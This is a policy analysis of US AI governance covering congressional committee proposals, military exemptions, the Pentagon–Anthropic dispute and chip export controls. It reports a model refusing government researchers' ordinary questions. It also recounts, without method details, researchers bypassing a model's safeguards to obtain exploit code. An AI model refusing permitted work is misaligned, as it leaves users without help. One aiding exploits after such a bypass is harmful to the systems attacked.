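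*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the narrower proposal of a joint select committee to address the danger of automated AI research. The centre considers this danger serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint committee would suit this hazard better than it would suit most others, because any limit on automated research would also affect chips, defence and industry, and no existing committee could write it alone. One panel for both chambers could also save months of negotiation if it had power to report bills. Without that power, it could only publish recommendations, which the standing committees might not take up.

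### Objections and weaker alternatives

Ted Cruz objects to taking AI away from his Commerce Committee. His objection is strongest against a committee with exclusive power over AI bills, but neither Hickenlooper nor Luján has asked for one. Cruz also told reporters that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. He will no longer be chairman then, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, will probably succeed him.

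Some of the Democrats who will gain chairs in January also have doubts. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics", including the subjects the panel would cover. Sanders, who will probably lead the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the idea, according to WFTV. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some future House chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. They add that Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said where he stands.

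The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but they can also point to the poor record of earlier working groups and new committees, which produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it. The principles of the House AI task force included promoting innovation and protecting against harm, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). The task force also endorsed regulating AI sector by sector, which supports leaving AI with the existing committees.

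Those groups could not report bills, so their failure is weak evidence of how a committee with that power would do. But even a powerful committee's bills would face the filibuster and the veto, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override would need 67 senators and 290 representatives. Sponsors could try to avoid a veto by attaching a safety rule to the annual defence bill, but they would then need the Armed Services chairs to cooperate, even if another committee had written the rule.

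House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group led by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran. Its name combines the safety and capability agendas, and Lau and colleagues report that its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The joint purpose probably makes it easier to recruit Republicans, and it does little direct harm because a caucus cannot block bills or issue subpoenas. Without subpoena power, the caucus also could not make a company explain an incident.

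Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission of public officials and private experts like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission could draft recommendations without taking jurisdiction from any committee, but it could not report bills. Congress could also improve its expertise without creating a new committee. In the 1990s it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised all committees. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes proposals to rebuild the office, expand similar work at the Government Accountability Office or pay for more committee staff.

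### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has once before given a powerful joint committee jurisdiction over a new technology. The 1946 law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The committee could report bills to both chambers, so the same people wrote the House and Senate versions and could settle most differences before a vote. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which gave its members access to secrets that few others in Congress knew.

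The committee used this knowledge to promote nuclear power and often pressed the AEC to develop reactors faster. In 1957 two of its members, Clinton Anderson and Melvin Price, sponsored the law that limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident.

It also improved safety when the AEC was too secretive. In 1956 the AEC approved construction of a reactor near Detroit despite its own safety advisers' doubts, and withheld their report. Anderson objected, and the 1957 law gave the advisers a permanent legal basis and made their reports on reactor applications public. A committee with less expertise might not have known what to ask for.

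By the late 1960s, critics of reactor safety had little hope of persuading the joint committee, so they turned to other committees, the courts and the states. Baumgartner and Jones found that congressional hearings on nuclear power multiplied and became more critical as more committees took part. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977, dividing its work among several committees. Public opinion was also turning against nuclear power, so the move to new venues explains only part of the change in policy.

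### Homeland security and the cost of many committees

In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. It recommended one principal committee in each chamber. Officials who answer to so many committees spend a lot of time preparing testimony and can receive conflicting instructions, and no committee is clearly responsible if something goes wrong.

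The House made its Homeland Security Committee permanent in 2005, and the Senate assigned homeland security to an existing committee. But older committees kept much of their jurisdiction, including over transport security and the Coast Guard, and later counts of the panels overseeing the Department of Homeland Security exceeded 100. An AI committee that only complements the others could have the same result. The American testing centre, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA already answer to different committees, and all three would also have to answer to the new one. Hickenlooper and Luján probably promised that the new committee would only complement the others to reassure their chairs, but keeping that promise would allow little consolidation.

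### When gathering AI works against separating safety

Hickenlooper's committee would do more to bring AI under one panel than to separate safety from that panel's other work. His letter covers jobs, energy bills, farmers' water, competition and open-source innovation as well as catastrophic risk. According to Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, he also wants the United States to race China while regulating frontier models the way it regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes.

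The two reforms conflict most when one committee has sole power over both AI's growth and its hazards. Its members could then weaken a safety rule to protect the industry, and the rule's supporters would have no other committee to turn to. Companies would also know whom to lobby. House Democrats' party commission on AI already attracts industry money, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, which cites a campaign finance review by the news outlet The Lever. The donations do not show that members changed their positions, and two members, Lieu and Gottheimer, have proposed mandatory controls on frontier models.

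Separating safety can also scatter oversight further. A committee that handled only AI hazards would leave research funding, chip exports and military AI with their current committees and add one more panel. This would be a small problem for incident reporting, which requires little work from the other committees, but a much larger one for limits on automated research, which a safety-only committee could not write alone.

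Congress could reduce the conflict by creating a committee that has the power to report bills on frontier hazards but no duty to promote AI. The existing committees would keep their own investigations. Bills that also affected chips or defence could go to the safety committee first and then, with a deadline, to the committees responsible for those subjects. The chairs of the existing committees would lose some control over AI bills, so they would probably resist this more than they would resist the advisory panels that Hickenlooper and Luján described.

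## Military exemptions from AI safety rules

Many AI laws exempt military AI and leave it to other authorities, much as a safety-only committee in Congress would leave it to the Armed Services committees.

Legislators can define a military exemption by user, by purpose or by system. An exemption by user covers whatever the armed forces or intelligence agencies do. For example, American civilian agencies have to list their uses of AI every year, but the Defense Department does not. An exemption by purpose covers anyone who uses AI for defence or national security, including a private contractor. An exemption by system covers only AI made for defence. South Korea's AI Basic Act comes close to this, because it exempts only AI whose sole purpose is defence or national security and which a presidential decree specifies.

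Whether a law exempts military AI by user or by purpose affects which systems are exempt, including ordinary products. If soldiers use a commercial chatbot to sort out their pay, only an exemption by user clearly covers it. If a contractor runs software that picks targets, an exemption by purpose would cover it, but an exemption by user might not.

### The European clauses

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". National governments then widened the exemption. Article 2(3) of the final Act excludes systems sold or used, with or without changes, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a company that runs a targeting system for an army.

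The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes must comply, although its military use stays exempt. If a police force later adopts a system built for an army, the police force must make sure the system complies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 completely excludes "matters relating to national defence". Governments also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law.

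### One model for hospitals and an army

Suppose an AI company uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a frontier model. A software firm builds the model into a tool that decides which emergency patients French hospitals see first. The French defence ministry installs the same model on a classified network to help plan military operations.

| Who | Duties for the hospital tool | Duties for the classified network |
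|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Document it, test it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents | The duties continue, but how far they reach into the network is unclear |
| Firm that builds the tool | Manage risks, keep records and check the tool against the Act before sale, from December 2027 | None, if it builds the tool only for defence |
| User | Follow the instructions, have trained staff oversee the tool and keep its logs, from December 2027 | None |

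The hospital's duties depend on how it uses the model. It would have very few if it only used the model to draft letters. The developer's duties already apply because it sells the model in the EU at all, and also selling it to an army does not cancel them.

The Act doesn't settle what those duties require for the army's copy. Article 2(3) exempts military AI systems, but the frontier duties apply to models, the trained networks inside those systems. If the developer trains the army's copy further on military data, it might have to assess the military version too, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. The ministry could answer that Article 2(3) also protects national governments' powers over their own security, and that such an assessment would reveal its plans.

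If the model escaped its controls on the classified network, the hospitals might be running a model with the same flaw. The Act requires the developer to report serious incidents and makes no express exception for military ones. But the ministry has no duty under the Act to tell the developer about an incident, and secrecy laws might prevent it from doing so.

If a developer sold only to defence ministries, its systems would be exempt, and the clause on national governments' powers would probably protect its models too. The EU's highest court might still read the exemption narrowly. In 2020 it held that telephone and internet companies' duties to hand over data did not fall outside EU law merely because their aim was national security. It is also uncertain whether the exemption covers mixed uses, such as a military hospital that treats civilians as well as soldiers, because their purpose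 is hard to describe as exclusively military.

### Separate rules for the American military

The United States has no federal safety law for frontier models, and therefore no military exemption from one. The executive branch writes the military's AI rules itself.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Weapons must undergo realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt from the review.

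The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026. Congress has required the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days, but the department does not need Congress's consent to make one.

Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 covered American leadership in AI, military and intelligence use, and safety in one document. It made the civilian AI Safety Institute the main government contact for voluntary tests of companies' models. A companion framework banned a few uses, such as removing people from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others.

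It is doubtful whether the memorandum still applies. Biden issued it under his 2023 order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, when he also ordered a review of everything done under it. The administration did not announce a repeal of the memorandum that year, but Trump's June 2026 order has overtaken part of the testing arrangement by having the National Security Agency decide which models count as covered frontier models.

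On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department (which the administration calls the Department of War) to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. One supplier, Anthropic, was already refusing such a clause.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The defence department accepted these terms, gave the company a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

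That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its limits. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and now a member of the Super Intelligence Force, claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which he saw as a threat to military command. In a later declaration, he traced this to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

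On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He warned that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make the company provide Claude without limits. The second threat treated Anthropic as indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with labelling it a risk.

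Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses are beyond what current AI can do safely. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal decisions of 3 March were narrower and invoked two laws on supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

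Government lawyers also narrowed Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one.

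| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or manipulate one |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did missing steps in the procedure matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
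| What is the result? | The designation is void, and agencies may not carry out Trump's directive | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning rather than rejecting it. But the judges also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the military's systems.

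Lin found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a copy it had delivered. The department also tested each new version before approving it. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit focused on what happens before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so a defence system might "fail to engage" when commanders needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Katsas considered this training manipulation, although RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

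Katsas's concern is reasonable in principle, because a trained refusal, unlike a contract term, can stop a model in the middle of an operation, and tests may not reveal every refusal. But there was little evidence that this had happened in military work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the court relied on. In one, Claude refused questions from researchers at a government agency. Lin's order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and adds that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

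The other incident concerned an overseas military operation, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Steptoe writes that Anthropic had claimed the operation would break its terms. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use while talking to a software supplier, and that Amodei later told the department the company had no objection. The department might still have worried about future operations, but it had no example of Claude failing in one.

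Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the claim in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it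 had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battle management. RedState, by contrast, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted. The government's conduct has also been mixed. Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, another Anthropic model.

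### Safety limits set by contract

Anthropic's two limits covered subjects on which Congress had set no rule for military AI suppliers. A contract can fill such a gap only while the customer accepts it. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Lin's ruling protects a company only from punishment for refusing, and it would not keep the limits in place because the department remains free to change suppliers.

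The D.C. Circuit's ruling increases the financial risk of insisting on a safety limit, because a company that does so may lose a contract and other defence contractors may also have to remove its products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that a law associated with hostile suppliers could now apply to American companies whose limits conflict with military needs. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A smaller supplier with the same concerns might not risk raising them.

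Contractual limits are also hard to check. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so it might never learn that someone had broken its terms. It could reduce this problem by training the model to refuse, but the D.C. Circuit treated that conduct as a supply chain risk.

The government's supporters have a serious objection to private limits of any kind. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Nobody elected Amodei, and another company could use the same freedom to impose a limit for political or commercial reasons. This is a good argument for dropping a supplier, but a much weaker one for labelling it a security risk, because, as Lawfare points out, the government "doesn't need extraordinary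 powers to break up with a vendor".

A statute would address much of the objection. If Congress prohibited a particular kind of autonomous weapon, the rule would come from elected legislators and apply to every supplier, and a contract for "any lawful use" would automatically exclude that weapon.

### Whether to exempt the military

Defence ministries have good reasons to keep civilian regulators out of operations. An incident report from a classified network could reveal a target, a source or a weakness, and a civilian safety agency would need cleared staff and secure systems to receive it. Commanders are also accountable for the force they use. If a regulator could switch off a system during an attack, it might be unclear who was responsible for any deaths that followed.

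An exemption can also help a civilian law pass. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, and would probably have blocked an AI Act that let the Commission inspect their armies' software. Exempting military AI let them agree on the rest.

A military exemption removes from AI safety rules the uses in which a failure could do the most harm. A false warning of attack could start a war, which would kill far more people than a mistaken medical diagnosis. The exemption also lets the people with the strongest reasons to accept a hazard in return for an advantage judge the risk themselves, usually in secret.

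Companies could also relabel their products to qualify for an exemption. A company that sells face recognition for border control could describe it as a national security tool to avoid the EU's rules. A frontier developer would gain less from relabelling, because the EU exemption requires an exclusively military or security purpose and most developers want civilian customers. It might still build its most capable model under a defence contract first and sell a civilian version a year later. During that year, the model could escape its controls or a thief could steal its weights, and a civilian safety agency might have no right to know that the model existed.

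These arguments support a narrower exemption than the EU's. Secrecy and command responsibility mostly concern how an army uses a model. They matter less for the developer's earlier work, such as protecting the model's weights or testing whether it deceives its evaluators. A legislature could therefore exempt military use but still require this work from every developer, including those with only military customers. Specialists from the safety agency with security clearance could check compliance without learning what the army planned to do.

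Military use would still need its own rules. A directive offers weak protection because the department that wants the weapon can also waive the review. Congress could put the main requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law and require the department to report each waiver in secret to the Armed Services committees. A defence ministry should also have to warn a model's developer about a dangerous flaw, with operational details removed. The hospitals in the French example could then stop using the tool before the same flaw harmed a patient.

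## Chip exports, trade agreements and AI safety rules

Export controls restrict chips and models for military reasons, although most of the buyers are civilian. This is roughly the opposite of a military exemption, which takes defence uses out of a civilian safety law. Export controls are also the US government's strongest power over frontier AI. In June 2026 an export order led a company to withdraw two models from all customers, although no federal safety law gave anyone the power to stop a release.

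### How a chip licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods and technologies that need an export licence. It measures AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's, which come from Taiwan.

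Exports that require a licence may still be allowed. BIS can review applications case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means it usually rejects them. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review them too. BIS can also add a buyer to its Entity List, a blacklist, or notify a company in an "is informed" letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence.

### Three reasons for controlling chips

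Officials defend chip controls for three different reasons, and each would lead to a different rule.

| | Deny military advantage | Keep a commercial lead | Slow or monitor dangerous development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to restrict | Hostile states and companies that supply their armed forces | Foreign competitors, perhaps including allies | Anyone training very capable models, including American companies |
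| Where to set the limit | At the computing power that matters for weapons or intelligence | Just behind the best American products | At the computing power needed for a hazardous model |
| What to require | Checks on buyers and resale | Priority for American customers, perhaps a fee | Reports on large training runs, secure weights, safety tests |
| When to relax it | When the buyer is no longer a threat | When a rival sells an equally good chip | When developers can control the hazard |

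The military reason for chip export controls came first. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2023 rules as limiting China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The safety reason most influenced the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule gave buyers access to the best American models and large clusters of chips if they were willing to accept certain safety and security measures. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list.

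Even that rule served other aims. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips, China and other arms-embargoed countries had none, and dozens of countries in between, such as India and Poland, faced national caps on computing power. A laboratory in a closely allied country could therefore build a hazardous model with few limits, while a harmless Polish company might have to wait for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

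A single export licence decision can't serve military, commercial and safety aims equally well. Suppose an official has to decide whether Alibaba may buy 75,000 H200 chips. There are military grounds for refusing, since Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. There are commercial grounds for approving, because Alibaba might otherwise buy Chinese chips and help their makers improve. There could be safety grounds for either decision. Refusal might slow the training of a dangerous model, but a sale could come with a duty to report large training runs, which the United States cannot attach to a chip that Alibaba buys from Huawei. If the official approves the sale, outsiders cannot tell which aim decided it, and the Chinese government cannot tell whether better safety practices would make any difference to the next application.

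### The H20 and the Affiliates Rule

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China with a TPP of about 2,400 to stay below the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

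Officials openly described the H20 as part of a bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales belonged to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Lutnick also made the commercial argument that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. Neither argument resolves the concern about supercomputers, and a 15% payment would not make an H20 less useful in a supercomputer. The payment was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

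Few chips were sold under this bargain. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, largely before the licence requirement. It reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for August to October, after Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

The Affiliates Rule is an even clearer case of a security rule used as a bargaining item. It took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, so that a blacklisted firm could not buy through a subsidiary. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended. The rule had been in force for only six weeks, and the security risk from the subsidiaries had presumably not fallen in that time. In exchange for the suspension,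 according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), China suspended its October controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals.

BIS also added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS finding reported by S&P Global (2026). BIS may have been trying to protect the truce, but the gap does not prove it. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, observes that the government was increasingly using export controls as a foreign policy tool instead of mainly for national security.

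### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Those limits are just above the MI325X's specifications, so BIS seems to have chosen them to fit the two existing products.

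The conditions on chip exports to China come from different agendas. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers and block unauthorised remote users, which serves the military agenda. Exporters had to show that sales would not delay any American customer's order, and that China would receive no more than half as many units of each chip as American customers had received. These two conditions mainly protect a commercial lead, although BIS presents that lead as a national security benefit. None of the published conditions required information about what models a buyer would train, or how it would test and secure them.

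Each shipment also had to pass through an independent laboratory in the United States, which would check that the chips performed as the exporter claimed. The test could plausibly serve security by catching powerful chips sold as weaker ones. It also brings Taiwanese-made chips into the United States, where the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff instead of taxing an export. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a parallel tariff increase used the same performance thresholds.

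None of the nearly 880,000 chips that Commerce had approved for China had shipped by 11 May 2026. If the 50% cap applied to all of them, American customers would have to receive at least 1.76 million of the same products before the last chip could ship. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

The evidence that the H200 was itself a bargaining item is weaker than the evidence for the H20. The known price was money for the US Treasury, and no published Chinese concession matched it. But when a government sells an exception to a security rule, it encourages other buyers to ask what their own exceptions would cost.

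### The November rule on overseas data centres

Under the H200 policy, a Chinese company could still rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. BIS had long advised that providing computing power over the internet was a service outside its rules. On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim rule, effective three days later, that treats large-scale remote access differently.

Exporters now need a licence if they know chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and about 20 other places access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Commerce had approved chips totalling a hundred times this threshold for Alibaba alone, if they were H200s. WilmerHale notes in *US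 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new threshold without a licence.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts renting enough computing power to Chinese companies needs permission even if it had no part in importing the chips, and one that already does so must obtain a licence within 90 days. Exporters need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. BIS considers these countries likely routes for diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a similar requirement applies to exports to the United Arab Emirates, except for preapproved companies.

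Most of this follows from the aim of denying an adversary computing power. The rule identifies users by where their parent company has its headquarters, so an American or French laboratory could train a hazardous model in the same Malaysian data centre without triggering it. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos. This exemption fits a concern about advanced AI better than a general wish to hurt Chinese firms. The records that data centres must now keep on their customers could also help a safety agency find out who is training large models, if BIS shared them.

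The Nvidia scandal probably affected the timing of the BIS rule on remote access more than its content. BIS issued the rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned, and Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, attributed it to the controversy. But the House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited". A week after the rule was issued, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer at the centre of the scandal, and six other Southeast Asian companies.

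There are signs of bargaining here too, though they conflict. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi during what *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) calls a fragile trade truce. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and Bessent's Treasury leads the trade talks with Beijing. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two governments, which suggests that Beijing believed the truce covered chip controls. But if the administration had only wanted a smooth summit, it would have waited to announce the rule.

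The administration kept room to bargain later. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that BIS will judge applications case by case, so the agency can loosen the policy without changing its text. Commerce also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which would use a trade measure to punish a security policy failure.

### The June order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defence partners. Three days later Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter covered the company's own foreign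 staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that their method made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The company tested the same tasks on other models and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce that code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

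The safety, security and trade reasons for the order would each have justified a different measure. If the worry was that anyone could get hacking help from Fable, the remedy was to make Anthropic fix the safeguards for all users, since an American criminal could use the same trick. But the letter restricted only foreigners. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick gave a security reason: the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. That risk would have justified a ban on those countries, but hardly one on British hospitals or Canadian engineers.

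A trade motive is the hardest to find. The order cut off an American exporter from its foreign customers, and no official is known to have asked another country for anything in return. Retaliation is a more plausible hidden motive, because the Pentagon was already trying to exclude Anthropic over its limits on military use. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company it tried to restrict.

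The dispute ended mainly through a safety fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming tasks more often. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, citing "appropriate safeguards". He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, this time citing a new evaluation of diversion risks.

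The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that three of its advisory opinions did not treat remote use of software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a Fable user to a cloud service customer, who gets an answer but never sees the code or weights. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on many such answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this probably doesn't make access an export, because the export rules don't treat releasing ordinary compiled programs to foreigners in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

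The export order also gave the government leverage over safety testing, since the threat of such an order can now support a safety scheme that Congress has not made compulsory. Trump's executive order of 2 June had made early government access to frontier models voluntary. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to expand access before release and provide staff to work beside the government's testers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, S&P Global reports. He also said the letter had needed no review by other departments.

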